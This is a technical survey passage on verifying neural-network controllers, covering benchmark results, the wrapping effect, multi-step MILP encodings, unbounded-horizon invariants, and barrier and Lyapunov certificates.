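| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Control* | | | | | | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
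| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *Images* | | | | | | |
| CORA classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

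Alpha-beta-CROWN answered every control query in the table and 85% of the image queries. The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. Only the top two tools proved any of the 68 true properties of the smallest network, which has 275 parameters. The winning tool easily handled the largest network, which has 138 million, partly because some of its queries change only a single pixel. The percentages also depend on the choice of queries, since the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks left out images that simple linear bounds could verify.

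The entrant SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, so its results show how much splitting contributes. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties in ACAS Xu, 14 of 59 in LinearizeNN and none of the 6 in cersyve. On the CORA image classifiers, it proved 21 of the 25 properties that the winner proved. It probably did worse on the control queries because they often cover a large part of the state space, and in cersyve all of it, while an image query covers only small changes to one picture. Controllers therefore tend to need more splitting, which is feasible because they have few inputs.

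### ACAS Xu and the case-study controllers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype consisting of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs advice either to turn or to stay on course. One property to verify is that the network outputs "no conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away.

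In the original experiments, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT took one to three seconds on each of the first 45, excluding start-up time. Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress.

The controllers in Bacci and Parker's pendulum experiments are even smaller. The 2022 network has 128 hidden neurons and MOSAIC's has 192, and both have two inputs instead of five. Current verifiers can easily handle networks of this size, and so can MILP on a small enough region. The 2022 method's solver calls took an estimated 32 to 42 milliseconds on average.

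But each ACAS Xu query covers a single decision, not where the aircraft will be after following the advice or what the network will advise next. Verifying a control loop requires a new query for every abstract state, and MOSAIC built about 160,000 of these states. At 1.5 seconds per query, checking them one at a time would take almost three days. The regions are usually smaller than those in ACAS Xu and so easier to settle, and a GPU can process many of them together, but a verifier that does well in the competition may still be too slow to verify a control loop.

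## What happens over many time steps

A safety proof for a control loop has to chain many single-step analyses, each starting from the regions that the previous one produced. Over more steps, the regions grow because errors accumulate. The number of regions may also increase, because the verifier has to split them or follow several actions. Both problems occur with exact MILP and with network abstractions, and analyzing each region faster does not solve them.

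### The wrapping effect

Suppose that a system has two state variables and that every time step turns all states by 45 degrees around the origin. A square region keeps its size, but after one step it stands on a corner. A verifier that uses boxes has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one, which is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide. The next step tilts this larger square, so the next box is wider again by the same factor:

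| Steps | Width of the smallest box around the true region | Width of the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |

After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times too wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

Even if a MILP analyzed each step exactly and found the smallest possible box, the box would still be 32 wide after ten steps. Shorter time steps make the widening worse. A turn of 10 degrees widens the box by a factor of only 1.16, but a full circle then takes 36 steps, and the final box is about 200 times too wide.

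Splitting the starting square into 100 smaller ones reduces the error. Each piece grows from a width of 0.1 to 3.2 over ten steps, and together the pieces cover a square 4.1 wide instead of 32. But the number of pieces multiplies with each added state variable.

Using a shape other than a box can avoid this error. An octagon has faces at 45 degrees, so it fits the tilted square exactly, and a zonotope can fit the square rotated by any angle. The error also grows more slowly in many control loops than in this example, because the controller pulls nearby states together. If each step here also shrank all distances by 30%, the boxes would stop growing.

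### Encoding several steps together

A verifier can also avoid the intermediate boxes by putting several time steps into one MILP. For three steps, the program has variables for the states s(0), s(1), s(2) and s(3), and three copies each of the network and the equations of motion. Only s(0) has to lie in a given region. The solver finds the lowest and highest value of each variable in s(3), which gives a box for the third step alone.

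In the rotation example, two turns of 45 degrees make one turn of 90 degrees, which maps the square onto itself. Encoding two steps together therefore gives a box of width 1 instead of 2. A verifier that enclosed the region only after every second step would never lose precision on this system.

The network makes many time steps slow to verify, because each step adds a copy of it with its own binary variables. Bacci and Parker's pendulum network has 128 hidden neurons, so 20 steps could require 2,560 binary variables. In the worst case, each added step multiplies the number of on/off combinations by 2^128.

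Most neurons are stable over a small region, so the real number of binary variables is usually far lower. In an example from *Polyhedral Enclosures*, a controller with 500 neurons steers a simple car, and the encoding needed binary variables for only five neurons. If that number held at every step, ten steps would need 50 binary variables for the network instead of 5,000.

The solver also needs bounds on every neuron in every copy. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gets these by first computing a chain of ordinary one-step boxes. The boxes widen over time, so later copies tend to have more unstable neurons and looser relaxations. *OVERT* also uses the boxes to bound the non-linear equations of motion, and these bounds loosen as the boxes widen. Encoding several steps together therefore reduces the wrapping effect but does not remove it, because wide boxes still slow the solver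 and reduce precision somewhat.

### Mixing short and long queries

OVERT, the method behind the OVERTVerify tool, combines one-step and multi-step computation. It computes one-step boxes for several steps, uses a multi-step MILP to replace the last box with a tighter one, and continues from there. For a pendulum over 25 steps, Sidrane and colleagues computed tight boxes at steps 10, 20 and 25. This combination proved the pendulum safe, which one-step boxes alone were too loose to do.

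These are the results for some of their tasks:

| Task | Hidden neurons | Steps | Steps with tight boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | 99 seconds |
| Pendulum | 100 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | Just under 12 minutes |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 75 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | 232 seconds |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 300 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | Over 18 hours |
| Car | 300 | 10 | 5, 10 | Under 15 minutes |
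| Adaptive cruise control | About 60 | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | Under 15 minutes |

For the cart, verifying a network with four times as many neurons took about 280 times as long. The benefit of long queries also varied. For cruise control, they tightened the boxes only modestly, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to how that control loop behaves.

They also tried asking a yes-or-no question instead of computing boxes. The solver looks for any run that starts in the permitted region and enters the unsafe set at a given step, and a single MILP encodes all the steps up to that point. For the 300-neuron cart controller, this reduced the time from over 18 hours to less than nine minutes. The last query covered 15 steps and could have had up to 4,500 binary variables, so the number of binary variables alone is a poor guide to solving time. But each new safety question requires a new search, while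 a user can check computed boxes against any number of unsafe sets.

Sidrane and colleagues chose the lengths of the queries by hand. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automated this choice. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm works in two phases:

1. It encodes one step from the starting region, then two steps, then three, always beginning at time zero. After each query, it uses the highest time per step so far to estimate whether a longer query would still leave enough time to reach the horizon.
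2. When the budget no longer allows a longer query, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly equal length. If the longest query covered 10 of 25 steps, for example, it would make jumps of eight and seven steps.

The first phase keeps the early regions tight, which matters because later steps magnify early errors. With an unlimited budget, the algorithm would never leave this phase, and every box would come from a single MILP starting at time zero.

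Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on two car controllers over 10 steps. They measured error by dividing the total volume of the computed boxes by the total volume of the smallest boxes around a million simulated runs:

| Neurons | Method | Time (seconds) | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One step at a time | 10.3 | 37.7 |
| 100 | Lengths chosen by hand | 400 | 4.90 |
| 100 | Lengths chosen automatically | 117 | 3.89 |
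| 200 | One step at a time | 11.1 | 37.9 |
| 200 | Lengths chosen by hand | 378 | 5.29 |
| 200 | Lengths chosen automatically | 131 | 4.43 |

The one-step boxes look much worse by volume than by width. For the smaller controller, they were on average 1.88 times as wide as the simulated ones, compared with 1.28 times for the automatic method. The car has four state variables, so moderate errors in each one multiply into a large error in volume.

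The algorithm is a heuristic, so a larger time budget does not guarantee tighter boxes. A query can also overrun its budget, because the time estimate assumes that solving time grows linearly with the number of steps. Sidrane and Tumova acknowledge that the growth may be exponential.

The same mixture also works backwards in time, from a target set to the states that can lead to it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses it this way, again to limit the error that builds up from enclosing every step in a box.

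### Looser dynamics, longer queries

OvertPoly, the tool introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, can encode more steps at once than OVERTVerify because its encoding of the equations of motion takes less computation. In one test, on a simplified aircraft with six state variables and a ReLU controller, OVERTVerify took more than three hours on a three-step query. OvertPoly took less than three hours even for 20 steps, but its final region was several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. Both tools encoded the network exactly, so most of the looseness probably came from how the equations of motion were encoded.

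Part of OvertPoly's speed comes from leaving out irrelevant constraints. In the cruise-control benchmark, each equation depends on only two or three of the six state variables. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports that a version that ignored this structure took 186 seconds, while the normal version took 12.

Hybrid zonotopes also keep the exact structure of a region from step to step. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some multipliers may only be −1 or 1, so one formula can describe a union of many separate pieces. A verifier can carry this formula forward without enclosing it in a box. The formula gains binary multipliers as the network's neurons switch on and off, so it grows much as a multi-step MILP does. *Polyhedral Enclosures* classes the two methods together and describes OVERTVerify as one of the most scalable of the group.

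### Fixing binary variables in advance

Some controllers are recurrent networks, which take in the current observation and a memory of numbers stored at the previous step. Their actions can therefore depend on all observations so far. The verifier has to track the memory as well as the physical state.

An early MILP method by Akintunde and colleagues unrolls a recurrent network into a larger network without memory, which grows with every time step. Hosseini and Lomuscio later encoded the recurrent network directly. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, added bound propagation to the direct encoding. Their verifier first propagates bounds through the network and the system for all the steps. If these bounds don't prove the property, it builds a multi-step MILP without binary variables for the neurons that the bounds show to be always on or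 always off.

They illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0:

- y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- z(t) = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z(t−1))

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for y1 and a lower bound of 0 for y2, so z can rise by at most 1 per step. Its upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This proves that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. In fact z is always 0, because y1 is never greater than y2. A MILP can prove this because it encodes the inputs that y1 and y2 share.

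Even the loose bounds show that x1 + x2 is never negative, so the neuron for y2 is always on. The MILP therefore needs two binary variables per step instead of three.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon. The controller had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and the task was to decide whether the craft's tilt would be below 6 degrees (π/30 radians) after a given number of steps. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of 10,000:

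| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | Under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | Ran out of time | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | Ran out of time | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Bound propagation alone settled the first three steps of this task almost instantly. From the fourth step on, the verifier also needed the MILP. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up over the previous method as around an order of magnitude at longer horizons, but their figures for ten steps show a factor of 3.5 to 4.1, depending on the permitted tilt.

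### How many steps a speed-up buys

When a controller picks from a list of actions, the number of abstract states can grow at every step. Suppose that each state leads to b new ones on average. After T steps there are about b^T states. A verifier that is r times as fast can handle r times as many states in the same time, so it reaches a longer horizon T′ where

b^T′ = r × b^T

Taking logarithms gives the number of extra steps:

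T′ − T = ln r / ln b

With b = 5 and r = 15, this is 1.7 steps. The table shows other cases:

| Speed-up | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 150 times | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 million times | 19.9 | 12.6 | 8.6 |

Bacci and Parker did not report b, but the total number of states gives a rough idea. If one starting region led to 160,000 states over seven steps, the growth per step was about the seventh root of 160,000, or 5.5. The same calculation for their MILP runs with boxes and no merging of regions gives:

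| Experiment | Steps | States | Estimated growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC, pendulum | 7 | 160,000 | 5.5 |
| MILP, pendulum | 6 | 16,695 | 5.1 |
| MILP, cruise control | 7 | 24,184 | 4.2 |
| MILP, bouncing ball | 20 | 23,337 | 1.7 |

These estimates are crude because the totals include the states from earlier steps and may come from more than one starting region. The growth may also differ from step to step.

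They help explain why MOSAIC's speed extended its horizon so little. MOSAIC built states at least 13 times as fast as the MILP method but completed only one more step on its pendulum task. With b = 5, a 13-fold speed advantage adds 1.6 steps. The two pendulum tasks differed in their controllers, actions and sources of randomness, so comparing them doesn't test the formula. But the calculation does show that seven steps against six is weak evidence for either approach.

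The MILP method probably could not have completed a seventh step within the three-hour limit. Its six-step runs took about 70 minutes, and five times as many states would have taken nearly six hours.

The number of steps a verifier can complete depends heavily on the task. The same MILP method reached 20 steps on the bouncing ball with about as many states as it needed for seven steps of cruise control. Reducing b therefore helps more than raising speed. A verifier limited to 160,000 states can complete about 7 steps if b is 5.5, 11 if b is 3, and 17 if b is 2. One way to reduce b is to merge regions, though this loses some precision.

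A similar rule applies to multi-step MILPs, where the number of cases grows instead of the number of regions. In the moon-landing test, for all three tilt limits tested, the previous method could have completed eight steps but not nine in the time Hosseini and colleagues' method took for ten. A roughly fourfold speed-up therefore added about two steps.

### Controllers that output a force

When a controller outputs a force or a steering angle, one region can lead to a single larger region instead of a separate successor for each action, so b can stay at 1. This is why Sidrane and colleagues could test tasks with horizons of up to 55 steps. For such controllers, the accumulated error usually matters more than the number of regions.

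Splitting can make the number of sets multiply again at each step. Sidrane and colleagues ran NNV, a verifier based on star sets, on the 75-neuron cart controller. By the eighth step it was tracking nearly two million polyhedra, about sixfold growth per step, and it did not finish within 12 hours. On the 50-neuron pendulum controller, NNV finished in 483 seconds, but its regions were too loose to prove safety.

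Other tools keep a single region but describe it in more detail than a box does. A Taylor model represents each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval for the remaining error. Because the variables are all expressed in terms of the same starting values, the verifier can track how they depend on one another, much as a multi-step MILP does but without binary variables. Polynomial zonotopes work similarly, by allowing a zonotope's multipliers to appear in products and powers.

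ARCH-COMP, the competition that includes the pendulum benchmark, tests such tools on whole control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the equations of motion, while JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously instead of holding each action until the next step, so its results are for slightly different systems. NNV and Polar did not take part in 2026.

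The table shows the time in seconds for each proof:

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 50 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 300 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
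| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 30 | 192 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 192 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 128 | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 128 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 512 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The pendulum's starting angle now ranges from 1.0 to 1.175 radians instead of 1.0 to 1.2, and all three tools proved this version safe.

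None of the four tools relies on MILP, and most of the proofs took seconds. In the earlier comparison of MILP tools, OvertPoly needed more than an hour on the unicycle, with the same number of neurons and control steps as in the competition. The times are not directly comparable because the competition used continuous equations of motion and different hardware, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a several-hundred-fold difference.

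The results also show how much a tool's performance depends on the set-up. CORA failed to verify the cart and the unicycle in the *Polyhedral Enclosures* tests, but proved both in under ten seconds in the competition. The earlier tests used a discrete-time version of CORA and a different time step for the cart, so the failures do not show a general limit of polynomial zonotopes.

Several proofs required splitting the starting region. CROWN-Reach divided it into 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor and 640 for the navigation controller with ordinary training. JuliaReach used 240 pieces for the cart. These splits happen once, at time zero, so they multiply the work by a fixed factor, however long the horizon is. MOSAIC splits regions at every step, so the number of pieces can multiply as the horizon grows.

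The training method also had a large effect on verification time. CORA verified the safety of the robustly trained navigation controller about 180 times as fast as that of the ordinary one. The robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which should make its outputs vary less across a region.

### Where set-based tools still fail

The longest benchmark is a pole on a cart, with a control step every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. The pole and cart have to settle almost perfectly by the eighth second and stay there. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after reducing each side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length. The box has four dimensions, so the proof covers 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. CROWN-Reach could not decide the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the analysis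 more conservative, since each step adds an interaction between the network and the system.

Spacecraft docking is difficult because the speed limit depends non-linearly on the distance from the other spacecraft, even though the equations of motion are linear. JuliaReach verified the speed limit only after the range of starting velocities was halved.

These results show that verifying 50 time steps is realistic for a small controller that outputs a force, without analyzing the network exactly. The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, so how the tools would handle much larger ones remains untested here.

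### A collision-avoidance system in the loop

VerticalCAS is the competition's only benchmark with a list of actions. It is a simplified version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu. Every second, one of nine networks selects one of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend", and that advice determines which network is used next. Each network has 100 hidden neurons and three inputs: the relative altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet.

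The pilot can follow most advice with any of three accelerations. Over the benchmark's ten steps, this allows up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of pilot choices, even if there is no uncertainty about the advice. The original property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for every sequence.

The organisers let tools avoid this growth by fixing the pilot's behaviour. The pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same answers:

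| Starting climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| −22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| −25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| −28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Every answer took less than half a second, but the unsafe results are stronger evidence about the original property than the safe ones. The pilot is free to choose these accelerations, so each failure is also a failure of the original system. The safe results at −19.5 feet per second cover only two of the many possible patterns of behaviour. Moving towards the other aircraft at every step may not be the most dangerous pattern, because a different choice early on could lead the network to give worse advice later.

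A verifier could cover all the choices with a fixed grid, rounding every successor up to whole cells as Jin and colleagues' verifier does. This limits the number of regions, because two successors that fall in the same cell no longer need separate treatment. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so dividing each into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million cells. The verifier has to analyse each network at most once per cell, however many steps follow.

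Speed matters much more here than the formula for extra steps suggests. At MOSAIC's rate of 53 states per second, 3.2 million cells would take about 17 hours for one network. A verifier 15 times as fast would need little more than an hour, or could handle 15 times as many cells in the same 17 hours. However, the rounding adds error at every step, as re-boxing does. Halving the cells' width in all five dimensions would reduce this error but multiply the number of cells by 32, so even a 15-fold speed-up would not offset one such refinement.

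## Proving safety for unlimited time

A grid limits how many different regions the search can reach, so it must eventually run out of new ones. A search without a grid can also end if every region reached at some step lies inside regions already analysed, because later steps then cannot lead anywhere new. The regions visited by that point form an invariant. If none of them touches the unsafe set, the system is safe however long it runs.

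Bacci and colleagues used MILP to find such invariants for reinforcement-learning controllers. A verifier can also check a condition on a single time step over the whole state space, instead of following the system forward.

### When the search closes

In the earlier system, the next state is x − f(x), where f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and x starts between −1 and 1. The joint MILP encoding gives a next state between −1 and 0.5. This range lies inside the starting range, so x stays between −1 and 1 forever, and the search can stop after one step.

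A verifier that bounds x and f(x) separately gets a range of −1.5 to 1, which extends outside the starting region. The next two steps give −2 to 1 and −2.5 to 1, and the search never finds a range that contains the next one. The system is still safe, but the verifier cannot prove it this way, however fast it runs.

Exactness is not essential, though. Linear bounds that keep track of x also give −1 to 0.5 and complete the proof after one step. Even separate bounds work if the verifier first splits the region at x = 0 and finds the exact range of f in each half. The next state then lies between −1 and 0 for the left half and between −0.5 and 1 for the right half.

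Checking whether one template polyhedron lies inside another takes little computation. Both have faces in the same directions, so the verifier only has to compare one number per face.

### Three control tasks

Bacci and colleagues trained controllers for three tasks and limited verification to 300 seconds per controller. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball.

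- **Bouncing ball:** The ball starts at a height of 7 to 10 metres, and its speed falls by 10% at each bounce. The controller can hit it downwards or do nothing, and has to keep it bouncing.
- **Cruise control:** A car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The controller accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared and must not hit the car ahead.
- **Pole on a cart:** The controller pushes the cart left or right and must keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright.

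The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs:

| Task | Template | Controllers proved safe | Step at which the search closed | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, perfect sensors | Hand-chosen | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | Hand-chosen | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
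| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | Hand-chosen | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | Hand-chosen | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

The cruise-control search ran for 467 steps but kept only 610 polyhedra, or about 1.3 per step. If each polyhedron had led to two new ones, the number would have passed a million after 20 steps.

Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety under sensor error, but their method cannot show that a controller is unsafe. The other 17 may have failures, or the verifier may have run out of time or raised false alarms. Sensor error makes both actions possible in a wider band around the decision boundary, which also makes the analysis harder.

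The cruise-control set-up, as printed, includes starting positions from which no controller could avoid a crash. The follower starts at 36 metres per second, closing the gap at 8 metres per second. Full braking takes eight seconds to match the speeds, during which the gap shrinks by 32 metres, but the starting gap can be as small as 30 metres. The software probably used different values, but if it used the printed ones, the 20 proofs must be wrong.

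### Why boxes and octagons failed

Boxes were enough for the ball because its height and velocity stay within a limited range. On the other two tasks, neither boxes nor octagons produced any proofs.

In cruise control, boxes do not preserve the exact gap between the cars. Suppose the lead car is 100 to 110 metres along the road and the follower is always exactly 30 metres behind it. A box contains only a separate range for each car, with the follower at 70 to 80 metres, so it allows any gap from 20 to 40 metres. In an example by Bacci and colleagues, such errors grew until the boxes included a crash.

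Octagons can bound the gap between the two cars, so they were enough to show that it stayed safe. But they also bound each car's position. The lead car moves 2.8 metres per step, so each new octagon extends further along the road than the earlier ones cover, and the search never finishes.

The hand-chosen template sets upper and lower bounds on the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration. It leaves out the cars' positions, which, once the gap is known, affect neither the network's inputs nor the next gap. A state 10 kilometres down the road can therefore fall inside a region from the first few seconds. The same template worked for 20 controllers, so an engineer would need to design it only once for each task.

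For the pole on a cart, the template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity. It leaves the cart's position and speed unbounded, so a proof would have to cover every position and speed, and a trained network is unlikely to keep the pole up at all of them. When the cart is far enough along the track, its position usually outweighs the pole's angle in the network's sums, so the network pushes the same way whatever the pole does, and the pole falls. The successful proofs may therefore depend on the big-M constant, which can exclude very distant positions from the encoding, or on limits that Bacci and colleagues did not report.

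### Slow analysis, unlimited horizon

MOSAIC stopped at seven steps and about 75,000 states on its own version of the cart task. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the MILP method took about 1.4 seconds per polyhedron in its final result, roughly 60 times as long as MOSAIC took per state, but it needed only 125 polyhedra to prove safety for unlimited time. The final count leaves out redundant polyhedra, so the real difference in speed was smaller.

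Several differences between the experiments explain this result:

- MOSAIC used boxes over all four state variables, while the MILP method's template ignored two of them.
- MOSAIC had to bound a probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. Bacci and colleagues' 2021 model had no probabilities, so the verifier could discard any region it had already covered.
- MOSAIC had to split regions by action, while the MILP method's constraints made this unnecessary.

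Only the last of these is an advantage of MILP itself. Bacci and colleagues did not try linear bounds with the same templates, so their results do not show that a fast abstraction would have failed to close. A faster method might have proved more controllers safe within 300 seconds.

The MILP method requires a list of discrete actions and a hand-designed template, and its search may never finish. Bacci and colleagues suggest extending the method to continuous actions and refining the abstraction automatically.

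Probabilistic controllers pose a more basic obstacle. Bacci later described an invariant as highly unlikely for them, because they have some chance of choosing any action in any state. A safe invariant would have to hold for every possible sequence of actions, including one in which a car always accelerates.

With such a controller, the car would almost certainly crash if it ran forever. Suppose the car accelerates with probability at least 0.1 in every state, and 50 accelerations in a row always cause a crash. The chance of such a run is at least 10^−50 on each attempt, so with unlimited attempts it happens eventually. The expected wait could still be far longer than the age of the universe. For these controllers, a limit on the probability of failure over a realistic period is more useful than a proof for unlimited time.

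### Barrier functions

A barrier function assigns a number B(s) to every state s. For a system that moves in time steps, it proves safety if three conditions hold:

- B(s) is negative for every unsafe state.
- B(s) is zero or positive for every starting state.
- If B(s) is zero or positive, so is B(s′), where s′ is the next state.

The states with B(s) ≥ 0 then form a safe invariant. For the system x − f(x), suppose states outside the range −1 to 1 are unsafe. The function B(x) = 1 − |x| works because every next state lies between −1 and 0.5.

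In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition concerns the rate at which B changes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, used the condition

dB/dt + B ≥ 0

wherever B is zero or positive. B can then shrink towards zero no faster than e^(−t), so it never becomes negative.

They verified *control* barrier functions, which require only that some permitted control input satisfy this condition. An engineer can use such a function in a safety filter that overrides a controller's unsafe choices. Verifying the controller itself requires proving that the condition holds for the input the network chooses.

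### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target state, such as a pole standing upright and still. Its value V(s) has to satisfy these conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V decreases at every step, so V(s′) < V(s) unless s is the target.

Requiring a function to decrease as the system runs is stronger than requiring safety. In the system x − f(x), a state between −1 and 0 never moves, so no function can decrease there. The system is safe, but it does not settle at zero from those states.

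A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. The set of states with V(s) ≤ c is an invariant if V decreases throughout it. If this set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for unlimited time.

The verifier usually checks the conditions only within a box, which need not be an invariant itself. One system that Yarbrough and colleagues tested with their verifier Hyperlyve, described below, has the equations

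dx1/dt = −x1 + x1·x2 and dx2/dt = −x2

on a box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. At the corner (10, 10), x1 grows at a rate of 90, so the system leaves the box immediately, even though it eventually settles at zero. The check therefore guarantees that the system stays inside the box only for starting states in a set V(s) ≤ c that fits entirely within it.

### From a long horizon to many short queries

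Each condition requires an inequality to hold at every state in some region. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function into one function,

F(s) = V(s) − V(s′)

and use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that F is positive over a box. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, a 2025 survey, describes many verification problems as positivity checks of this kind. A MILP can solve them exactly if all the parts are piecewise linear.

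The verifier thus replaces a long horizon with many queries, each covering a single time step. No query starts from another query's over-approximation, so errors do not build up over time, and a GPU can process many queries together. However, the verifier has to cover the whole region where the condition must hold, including states the system may never reach.

Speed also helps more here than in a forward search. A verifier that is 1,000 times as fast can check 1,000 times as many boxes in the same time, whereas in a forward search it would add only a few time steps. The extra boxes could each be about 32 times narrower in each direction with two state variables, 5.6 times narrower with four, and only 2 times narrower with ten.

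Someone still has to find the certificate, the barrier or Lyapunov function that proves such a property. A common method is to train a neural network to satisfy the certificate's conditions at sampled states. The verifier then looks for states that violate them, and training continues with these counterexamples until none remain. A check can fail because the proposed function is wrong, even if the controller is safe.

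### Barrier functions checked with linear bounds

Vertovec and colleagues needed bounds on the gradient of B as well as on its value, because the gradient determines how fast B changes. The calculation multiplies quantities that both vary over a region, so they replaced each product with linear bounds. If a is at least a0 and b is at least b0, for example, then (a − a0)(b − b0) ≥ 0, which gives

a·b ≥ a0·b + b0·a − a0·b0

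They divided the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and split any undecided simplex along its longest edge. Regions where B or the barrier condition was close to zero needed the most splitting.

The method fully verified all six benchmarks, which include several systems with two state variables and a cart-pole system with four. The networks had 128 to 512 hidden neurons with tanh activations. The fastest proof took 1.7 seconds and used 1,432 regions, and the slowest took 36 minutes and used 3 million. All the proofs ran on a desktop PC with a modest GPU.

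For comparison, Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, on four of the benchmarks. It ran out of time on two and took over 300 times as long on the other two. They did not test MILP.

### Lyapunov functions checked with MILP

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained ReLU controllers together with Lyapunov functions. They divided the state space into boxes and, for each box, maximised V(s′) − V(s). If the maximum is negative, V decreases everywhere in the box.

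The program contains one copy of the controller and two of the Lyapunov function, one for each state. It bounds the neurons with interval arithmetic and encloses the equations of motion with linear bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN. Even this MILP verifier therefore depends on fast approximate bounds, and its maximum can be too high because the equations are approximated. Some of the Lyapunov functions contain squared terms, which turn the problem into a harder mixed-integer quadratic program.

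They tested six types of Lyapunov function on a pendulum and on a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. They trained each type five times on each system, and 59 of the 60 runs succeeded within the 15-minute limit. The average time for each type, including training, was between 1.2 and 6 minutes.

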